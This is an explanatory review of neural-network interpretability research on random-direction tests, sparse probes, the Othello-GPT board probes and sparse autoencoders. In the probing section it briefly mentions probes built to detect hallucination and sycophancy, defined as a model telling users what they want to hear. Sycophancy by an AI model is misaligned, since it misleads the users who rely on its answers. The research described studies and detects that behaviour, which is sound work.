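Suppose a layer has 256 neurons, each representing a different one of 256 equally common concepts, and each image contains one concept at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. A random direction gives every neuron a positive or negative weight, and the two largest weights will typically be about 0.18 and 0.16. The images that score highest along this direction will therefore all contain the concept with the largest weight, at nearly full strength. They will look as coherent as the top images for that concept's neuron.

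So the 2013 test would find random directions meaningful even in a perfectly local layer. It does refute the common inference that a neuron must be a natural unit of the network because the images that activate it most have something in common.

The 2017 test gives a different result for the same imaginary layer. Suppose we select the 1 in 256 images that activate each neuron or direction most, which matches how often each concept occurs. The images selected for a neuron are exactly those that contain its concept, so its IoU is 1. The images selected for a random direction cover about seven concepts, and only about a third contain the main one, so its IoU is about 0.2. Some random directions also share a main concept. If 256 of them each get their main concept by chance, they cover only about 162 different concepts.

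AlexNet's units are already much less precise than these imaginary neurons, so a similar loss would push many of them below an IoU of 0.04. Zhou and colleagues show a real case of the mismatch in the rotated layer. The top image patches for one direction consistently showed heads, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit for heads.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also said both results broadly matched their experience. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, they found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. They also found that looking at only a few strongly activating examples could give a misleading picture of what a neuron detects. One neuron seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, but a wider range of examples showed that it responded to the texture of fur,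 and even to a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another responded to cats, foxes and cars.

### What makes the neuron axes special

The previous section attributed the special status of neurons to the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this explanation directly, using new activation functions that single out directions other than the neuron axes. After training, activation vectors clustered around those directions rather than around the neuron axes. If the explanation is right, the special status of neurons results from a design choice, and a different design could give that status to other directions.

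Training methods also seem to affect how many units detect concepts. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training. It classified scenes slightly better than the standard version (50.5% versus 50.0%) but had far fewer concept detectors. The researchers suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns, but they didn't test this.

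Language models complicate the explanation. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran rotation tests on the residual streams of 12 language models. The residual stream has no nonlinearity on each coordinate. They matched each target to the single axis that correlated with it best on one part of the data, then measured the correlation on the rest. The targets were the units of other language models, brain scans of people reading, and linguistic properties such as grammaticality and how pleasant a word's meaning is.

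The original axes did slightly better than randomly rotated ones on every type of target. Between pairs of language models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs. For linguistic properties, the average advantage ranged from 0.018 for syntax to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through senses such as sight and touch.

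This preference for the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues suggest two possible explanations but didn't test either. The preference may come from Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. Or some coordinates of the stream may get most of their input from a few MLP neurons and so respond to the same things as those neurons.

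### Random directions are a low bar

A neuron can do better than a random direction and still be a poor choice of axis. de Varda and colleagues also used optimization to search for the best rotation for each target. On held-out data, these rotations beat the original axes on every target in all 12 models, usually by a much larger margin than the original axes beat random ones. They described the original axes as "partially canonical", meaning that individual coordinates carry some information of their own but most of the relevant structure doesn't line up with them.

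Vision networks may fit the single-neuron view better than language models do. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tuning of individual neurons matters or only the geometry of the whole population. According to de Varda and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Khosla's group found that the original axes of vision networks also beat random rotations, and came much closer to the best rotation than the axes of language models do.

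But even in vision networks, researchers have found directions that people understand better than neurons. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used an automatic measure of visual similarity to score each neuron or direction by how alike the five images that activated it most strongly were. The researchers grouped similar activation vectors from an early layer of the image classifier ResNet50 into 256 clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. These directions scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons. The automatic measure agreed only moderately with human judgements, and the score, like the 2013 test, depends on top images. But the directions also did better in a second test, in which a program had to match new images to the top ones, even when the new images activated the neuron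 or direction less strongly.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 participants for three experiments comparing how easily people interpret neurons and directions. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two further images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. For each neuron, the researchers learned a dictionary of ten directions from the images that activated it most and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

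| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, contrasting images of any kind | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, contrasting images of similar things | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrasting images of similar things | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Colin and colleagues added the second experiment because participants could sometimes solve the first one without recognizing the pattern. For example, if all the contrasting images showed monkeys, participants could simply pick the image without a monkey. The advantage of dictionary directions grew when the contrasting images showed similar things, though the researchers thought they had only partly fixed the problem.

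Participants did better with dictionary directions from deeper layers, but their performance with neurons showed no reliable trend with depth. ResNet50 and VGG16 looked about equally easy to understand when participants judged neurons, but ResNet50 looked easier when they judged dictionary directions.

The experiments didn't test random directions, so they don't show how far neurons are above that baseline. They also measured recognition of strongly activating images, not precision across a whole dataset. Still, neurons scored well above chance, so many of them have a recognizable pattern in their top images, even if a better direction exists.

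### Neurons that respond to what is missing

All of these vision experiments focus on inputs that produce high activations. A neuron can become more active because something is absent, but this focus makes it natural to interpret its activity as a sign that some concept is present.

In the layer with the four photographs, moving from a room to a field lowers neuron 1's activation by 6, whether or not there is a dog. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. By that definition, neuron 1 encodes the absence of a field. Such a neuron can have a negative weight on the concept and another source of positive activation, such as a second concept or a constant bias.

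In one experiment, a tiny network learned to tell whether an image contained a green pixel among several red and blue ones. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight on red and blue and a negative weight on green. The patches that activated this output most showed only red and blue, so someone who labelled it from those patches would miss the colour that decided the answer. The patches that activated it least showed the green pixel.

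Hesse and colleagues then looked for the same effect in full-sized image classifiers. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. A patch chosen because it produced very low activation in that unit reduced the average to 0.94. Such patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet50 and 615 of 768 in a vision transformer.

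These counts are less striking than they seem because the definition includes any concept that lowers the activation, however slightly. Almost any weighted sum with some negative weights will meet it. A random direction probably would too, so encoded absences don't distinguish neurons from random directions. Hesse and colleagues extended their definition to directions but tested only neurons.

To test whether absences affect a network's answers, they pasted eight low-activation patches around the edge of images that ResNet50 had classified correctly. This changed the answer in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. However, the patches could also have added evidence for a wrong answer. When the researchers capped every activation at its original value, so that the patches could only suppress neurons, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Absences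 therefore do affect the network's answers, but much of the first effect probably came from evidence the patches added.

Their experiment with photographs of skin lesions shows how testers could miss a network's reliance on the absence of a feature. In the training images, every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. A standard correction trained the network not to use the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. On new images without patches, the corrected network was right 77% of the time. But when the researchers added patches to the malignant images, it recognized only 17% of them, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Penalizing the network for this as well raised the figure to 43%.

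An inactive neuron can be just as ambiguous. A ReLU outputs zero both when the image contains nothing relevant and when it contains one concept that excites the neuron and another that suppresses it. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes many neurons in the visual cortex by both their most and their least activating images, with responses that vary roughly in proportion between the two extremes. To label an artificial neuron this way, a researcher has to look at its value before the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

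## What do probes show about how many neurons carry a concept?

Probing starts with a concept, whereas most of the experiments in the previous section started with a neuron or a direction and looked for a concept that fits it. A researcher chooses a concept, such as whether a text is in French, and trains a probe to detect it from a layer's activations. By limiting how many neurons the probe can use, the researcher can see how many it takes to detect the concept.

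### The linear probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations of the layer's n neurons, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights, and b is a bias. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the layer with the four photographs, weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and a bias of −12.5 give a sum of 2.5 for both photographs with a dog and −2.5 for the other two. The probe therefore gives a dog a probability of 0.92 when there is one and 0.08 when there isn't.

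To train the probe, the researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records the activation vectors and adjusts the weights and bias to minimize

−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ + α‖w‖²

N is the number of training inputs, and pᵢ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label of input i. The second term penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. The network doesn't change while the probe is trained. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

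A k-sparse probe can give nonzero weights to at most k neurons. In the photograph example, the best probe with one neuron classifies three of the four photographs correctly, and a probe with both neurons classifies all four correctly. Plotting accuracy against k lets us treat "local" and "distributed" as a matter of degree. If one neuron stands for the concept, accuracy is already at its highest when k = 1. If instead many neurons each carry a little independent evidence, and the concept shifts each activation by half a standard deviation, accuracy is about 60% with one neuron, 84% with 16 and 98% with 64.

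The curve depends on finding the best neurons, which is hard. A layer of 4,000 neurons has about 8 million pairs and 11 billion triples, so researchers usually take shortcuts, such as ranking neurons by how much their average activation differs between inputs with and without the concept. A shortcut that misses the best neurons makes the concept look more distributed than it is.

### One filter or many in image classifiers

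Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested combinations of units on the labelled images that Bau and colleagues had used to score single units. They worked mainly with AlexNet and called its convolutional units filters. In one task, the probe had to mark the pixels that show a concept. It used a weighted sum of on/off maps, which recorded where each filter was in the top 0.5% of its activations. In the other task, the probe had to decide whether an image contained the concept, using each filter's average activation over the image.

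Depending on the layer, combinations of filters did at least as well as a single filter for 76% to 92% of concepts when marking pixels, and for 85% to 90% when classifying images. Most of the exceptions seem to come from a lack of data. In the fifth layer, combinations did worse at classifying images for 133 concepts, and 103 of these had 20 or fewer positive training examples.

The number of filters needed varied with the kind of concept. In the fifth layer, which has 256 filters, accuracy at classifying images stopped improving at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. For marking which pixels show a concept, the best number was 8 for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Most concepts needed more than one filter but far fewer than the whole layer.

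The image-classification results may exaggerate the advantage of combining filters. Fong and Vedaldi chose the single filter by training a probe on the whole layer and keeping the filter with the largest weight, which isn't necessarily the filter that works best alone. The comparison for marking pixels is fairer because they tried every filter.

A single filter could also carry several concepts. One filter in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were each the best single filter for at least 20 different concepts. Some sharing was unavoidable there because the test had more than ten times as many concepts as the layer had filters, but many filters in the other layers were never the best choice for any concept.

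### One neuron for French, several for "social security"

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied sparse probes to MLP neurons in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 concepts, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of famous people. Their main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most examples of the concept and raises few false alarms. The table gives the average score across models and concepts, using the best layer in each case.

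| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Largest difference in average activation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Search for the best set, with a time limit | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

A single well-chosen neuron beat eight random ones, and adding seven more well-chosen neurons improved the score only modestly. Averaged across concepts, the curve looks closer to what we would expect if single neurons carried concepts than if many neurons shared them, but individual concepts differ greatly.

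Single neurons were best at identifying the general context of a text. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only in French text, in code in the programming language Go or in US patent documents. The Go neuron responded to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. When the researchers fixed the French neuron of the smallest model at zero, the model's prediction error on French text rose by 8%, with little change on other languages. In the largest model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, fixing one neuron at zero raised the error by only 0.2%.

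For each of 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", the probes found neurons in early layers that almost perfectly distinguished it from other phrases sharing one of its words. On ordinary text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron that detected "prime factors" responded most strongly to German words beginning with "Schönhe". Adding up the activations of three such neurons still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. Superposition predicts this result, since each neuron responds to many phrases but few other phrases activate all three.

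Some concepts needed many more neurons. A probe needed about 1,024 neurons to tell true statements from false ones with 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the probe was detecting a general signal that a statement had ended unexpectedly, rather than falsehood.

Neurons that represented context were mostly in the middle layers, while the first quarter of the MLP layers showed the strongest signs of superposition. Neurons in these early layers tended to combine large input weights with large negative biases, as in toy models where a negative bias removes interference. Gurnee and colleagues noted that this pattern could have another cause.

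Larger models represented concepts in fewer neurons on average, but not for every concept. Facts about people and programming languages became easier to read from one neuron as models grew, while parts of speech and two-word phrases barely changed. Some simple properties of the text became harder to read this way, possibly because one neuron in a smaller model splits into several in a larger one. For example, a neuron for words in capitals might split into separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

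A curve that rises with k is therefore not always a sign of superposition. A probe for athletes may need several neurons because the model has a separate one for each sport. A probe for living female footballers may need three, one each for being alive, being female and playing football. In both cases, every neuron could have a clear meaning, and the researcher has asked about a concept that the model builds from others.

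### Ten neurons can be enough without being special

Studies from 2026 also find that small sets of neurons can predict a concept, but they raise doubts about whether those neurons are special. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish 50,000 ordinary sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probes used coordinates of the hidden states passed between layers, not MLP neurons. A probe using about 10 coordinates, or 0.01% of the total, worked well on a separate test of grammar, but random sets of 10 also carried some of the information. They concluded that grammaticality is spread across most layers, with a disproportionate share in a few coordinates.

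*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-tests a claim that a small set of MLP neurons detects when a language model is making things up. The neurons still predicted hallucinations on several models and datasets. However, in tests on Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with other inputs to the probe, and the selected set was only moderately stable when the selection was repeated on resampled data. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and which one it uses may be almost arbitrary. The smallest number of neurons a probe needs to read a concept can therefore be far smaller than the number that carry it.

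A probe that uses the whole layer can make a concept look more widely spread than it is. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that a probe for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, spread its weight thinly over the residual stream of Gemma-2 models, with no large outliers. But the usual penalty on large weights tends to spread weight across correlated inputs, so evenly spread weights don't show that a probe using only a few inputs would fail.

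*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that a small set of neurons can carry a concept. It reports "value neurons" that carry information about expected reward. These neurons kept the same positions across datasets and models, and changing their activations had effects specific to reward, neither of which a high probe score alone can show.

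### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe is a trained classifier, so it might score well by learning the task from the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They called the probe's accuracy on the main task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity, which is different from the selectivity of a neuron.

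| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have memorized most of it. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes words easier to identify.

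*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unnatural comparison. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. Researchers still use adapted versions of the control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels only among hidden states from the same position in a model's written reasoning, so a probe can't beat this control just by detecting the position. All 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

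Sparse linear probes are less exposed to this problem because a probe with five neurons has only six adjustable numbers. They can still score well by picking up something simple in the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe score with a floor, which is how well simple inputs alone predict the concept, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input predicts it. The useful figure is how far the probe gets from the floor to the ceiling:

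(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one experiment, a probe covered about 80% of the distance from floor to ceiling both before and after the data changed, although its score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so the lower score didn't show a failure of the network. Garg also reexamined four well-known studies of language models. Some of their claims held up against a floor based on the text alone, but the text largely explained others.

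### Removing a direction and probing again

Neither control shows whether the network uses the information. One way to find out is to remove it. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces each activation vector h with

h′ = h − (w · h)w

This sets the dot product with w to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. The researcher then trains a new probe on the altered vectors. *Null It Out* (2020) repeats this cycle because a second probe can often still detect the concept along another direction. Once no linear probe beats chance, the researcher can check whether the network's behaviour has changed.

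Repeated removal can take more cycles than there are directions carrying the concept, as the four photographs show. A probe with equal weights on both neurons classifies all four correctly, with sums of 20 and 22 for the dogs and 13 and 15 for the others. After the researcher removes its direction, only the difference between the two activations remains. A dog still raises this difference by 1, and a new probe gets three of the four photographs right. Removing the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead eliminates the dog information in one step, because a dog moves the activations in that direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result for gender in word representations. One projection based on the groups' averages protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of repeated removal, and disturbed the remaining information less.

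Removing the wrong direction can also make a network appear to use a concept that it ignores. The output neuron in the earlier example has weights of −0.6 and 0.8 and ignores dogs. Removing the equal-weights direction changes its output from −5 to −6.3 for the empty room and to −7 for the room with a dog. A researcher could easily conclude that the network had been using information about the dog, when the removal had actually damaged the outdoors score. Removing the correct direction, (0.8, 0.6), leaves every output unchanged.

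### The board inside an Othello model

The best-known test of whether a network uses what a probe reads from it involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-tile board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of moves, such as "E3", without the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time.

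Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer, only slightly less often than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board, but not as simple directions.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for a different concept, whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). A linear probe for this concept reached 99% accuracy by the middle layers and 99.6% at its best, whereas linear probes for black and white never got above 75%.

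| Player to move | Colour of disc | Mine or theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
| Black | White | Theirs |
| White | Black | Theirs |
| White | White | Mine |

The table shows the reason for the difference. Suppose the network has one direction for "mine" and another for whose turn it is. Black discs are in the first and third rows, where the two readings are both high or both low. No weighted sum with a single cut-off can pick out those two rows. A linear probe can still recognize empty tiles, which make up about half the board over a game, but it has to guess the colour of the rest. It would then be right about three-quarters of the time, close to the measured 75%. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two readings, so it probably performed a step that the network never does.

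To test whether the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues added them to the residual stream at each layer, for example pushing a tile from "theirs" towards "mine". In 1,000 positions, they then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 that Li and colleagues achieved with a more complicated method. Pushing a disc towards "empty" left an average of only 0.02 errors.

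This is strong evidence that the directions influence the model's moves, but the board may not be the only thing it uses. From the middle of the game onwards, the model often had the right moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler rules may be enough to find moves when few tiles are empty. They didn't limit their probes to a few coordinates, so the experiment shows that a tile's state is represented as a direction, but not how many coordinates that direction needs.

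Even for the same game, a good probe score doesn't guarantee that changing a model's internal representation of the board will change its moves accordingly. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes could read the board about equally well at a given layer in models with one, four and eight layers. Yet changing the represented board changed the four-layer model's moves accordingly but not the one-layer model's.

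### Accurate probes with the wrong direction

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (late 2026) reports the same gap in other models. Probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both images and text. Changing one direction in a middle part of the computation had a selective effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL, it had no significant effect of the intended kind, and changing 16 directions at once didn't help.

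Sometimes the network uses the concept, but the probe finds the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) traces this to how researchers train probes. Without a penalty on large weights, probes for numerical quantities were accurate, but changing the network's activations along their directions didn't have the expected effect. Choosing the penalty by how well such interventions worked, instead of by accuracy, mostly solved the problem. Activations vary a lot along the resulting directions, which closely matched those that a separate method had found by optimizing the interventions themselves.

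A probe may also mix directions that the network uses with others that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations into the directions of a sparse autoencoder and ranks them by their importance to the probe and to the model's output. Ablating directions that were important to both changed the output much more often than ablating the same number that were important only to the probe. (Sparse autoencoders don't consistently beat ordinary linear probes at detecting concepts, according to results cited in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026).)

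### Reading, use and description

Probes can determine whether an observer can read a concept from a neuron or a pattern, but not whether the concept "sits in" it in either of the other two senses. The result depends on how the researcher defines the concept, which examples the test includes and what kind of probe it uses.

Probing a neuron and intervening on it can give different results. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predicted a person's gender, their occupation or whether they were alive, but ablating these neurons one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts. The model may have computed the fact earlier, or other neurons may have compensated for the ablated one.

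Probes give only partial evidence about whether a neuron is a good unit of description. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the random comparison text to affect the score. Another neuron, which picked out ice hockey players' names, turned out to respond to Canada. Gurnee and colleagues discovered this by looking at which words activated the neuron most on average, which doesn't require guessing the right concept in advance.

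## Do learned dictionaries of directions recover a network's concepts?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a layer's activation vectors. Researchers then try to work out what each direction represents. They don't have to choose the concepts in advance, as they do with a probe. If a layer uses superposition to store more concepts than it has neurons, a good dictionary should include a direction for each concept.

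### How a sparse autoencoder works

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version. An encoder takes a layer's activation vector x and computes one number for each of m directions, where m is usually many times the number of neurons:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ belong to direction i. A decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its number:

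x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Here dᵢ is direction i, usually scaled to length 1, and c is a constant vector. Researchers call a direction, together with its activation fᵢ, a feature. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, so most features are zero on any given input.

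In the pentagon of five concepts in two neurons, A alone gives activations of (1, 0). The encoder can remove the interference with a bias and a ReLU, as before, leaving feature A at 1 and the others at zero, so the decoder rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. B and E at a strength of 1.62 each would also add up to (1, 0), but the penalty is higher for that answer because its feature activations sum to 3.24 instead of 1. The penalty can also favour a wrong answer. When A and C are both present, they give the same neuron activations as a weaker B, but B alone has a lower penalty.

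The penalty also makes feature activations smaller than the strengths of the concepts they represent. If a concept has a strength of 1, the loss is lowest when its feature has an activation of 1 − λ/2. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the k largest activations for each input and setting the rest to zero.

Training does not assign meanings to features, so a researcher, or more often a language model, reads texts that activate a feature and writes a label for what they share. Researchers commonly check the label by having a language model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The label therefore describes a set of examples rather than a direction, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. The same direction with a different bias would pick out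 a different set.

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes an MLP layer's input and learns to produce that layer's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. The transcoder is therefore a sparse substitute for the layer's computation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites results in which learned features score higher than neurons on standard tests of interpretability, and transcoders score higher than SAEs. However, many transcoder features match single neurons.

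### The 2023 result

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic popularized the method in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, many of them polysemantic. One neuron, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

"Towards Monosemanticity" describes an earlier attempt to train models whose neurons would each respond to one concept, by allowing very few neurons to be active at once. This removed superposition but not polysemantic neurons, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose four equally common contexts each call for a different next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects only one context, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it detects two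 contexts, the model always guesses between two words, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions.

"Towards Monosemanticity" describes SAEs trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focuses on a dictionary of 4,096. One of its features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the feature was active, and 98% of those where it was strongly active. The feature's direction had absolute weights of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest weights were negative. The neuron that correlated with it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so a search through single neurons would have missed the feature. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which suggests that the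 model uses this direction. However, the feature often missed the prefix "al-", which a second Arabic feature picked up.

One of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations and not just the top ones. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a label for each feature or neuron, then used the label to judge which words that feature or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

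Two further checks suggest that the features reflect the model and not just the text or the method. A dictionary trained on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights contained many features for single words but few others that made sense. Bricken and colleagues also repeated the process on a second transformer with different random starting weights. The typical feature had a close counterpart there, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

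*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports a similar comparison for Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. On average, 100 randomly sampled features were more interpretable than 100 random MLP neurons, and the features were also more specific. Neither study compared the features with a dictionary of random directions.

### Telling concepts apart by activation level

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well single units separate known concepts, in a paper at the EACL conference on language processing. For each unit, they recorded how its activations were distributed for each of k concepts. They then computed

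D = √[(H(M) − average H(f_c)) / log₂ k]

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, f_c is the distribution for concept c, and M is the average of all k distributions. D is 0 if the unit behaves identically for every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. For example, a unit that is on for 80% of texts about sport and 20% of texts about business has a D of 0.53. The table gives the average D over all units for the language model Gemma-2-2B and two of its SAEs.

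| Concepts | Model's own units | SAE, about 16,000 features | SAE, about 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove one concept at a time without affecting the others. One method reduced each activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept. This method was more precise with SAE features than with the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set whole units to zero instead, features did better in only 19 of 40. Features evidently still represent several concepts, but at different activation levels, a difference that is lost if features are treated as simply on or off.

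The separability scores probably exaggerate the advantage of SAEs. A unit gets a perfect score of 1 if all its activations come from one concept, so a feature that is active on only one text in the dataset would get a 1 whatever it responds to. Larger dictionaries tend to have more features that are rarely active. The model's own units were also a weak baseline, because they were coordinates of the hidden state passed between layers rather than MLP neurons, and no nonlinearity favours individual coordinates there. Finally, the score needs concept labels from outside the model, as *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) points out, so it can't detect a concept that nobody labelled.

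Partly random dictionaries do about as well as fully trained ones on other standard tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs while keeping either the directions or the encoder weights at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when used as sparse probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit facts in the model.

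One of these baselines was only partly random. It kept each direction's overlap with its starting point at 0.8 or more, which still let the direction reach an overlap of about 0.6 with any target. Even so, the results show that a dictionary can score high on interpretability without having found the network's own directions.

### Splitting and absorption

Researchers choose the number of features in a dictionary, and that choice affects which concepts appear. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in their 512-feature dictionary. Their 4,096-feature dictionary had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting, and suggested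 that smaller dictionaries summarize a finer set of true features. Splitting can be useful, and here it revealed a distinction between kinds of base64 that nobody had looked for. But it also means that the number of features doesn't measure the number of concepts in the network, which affects any coverage score based on features.

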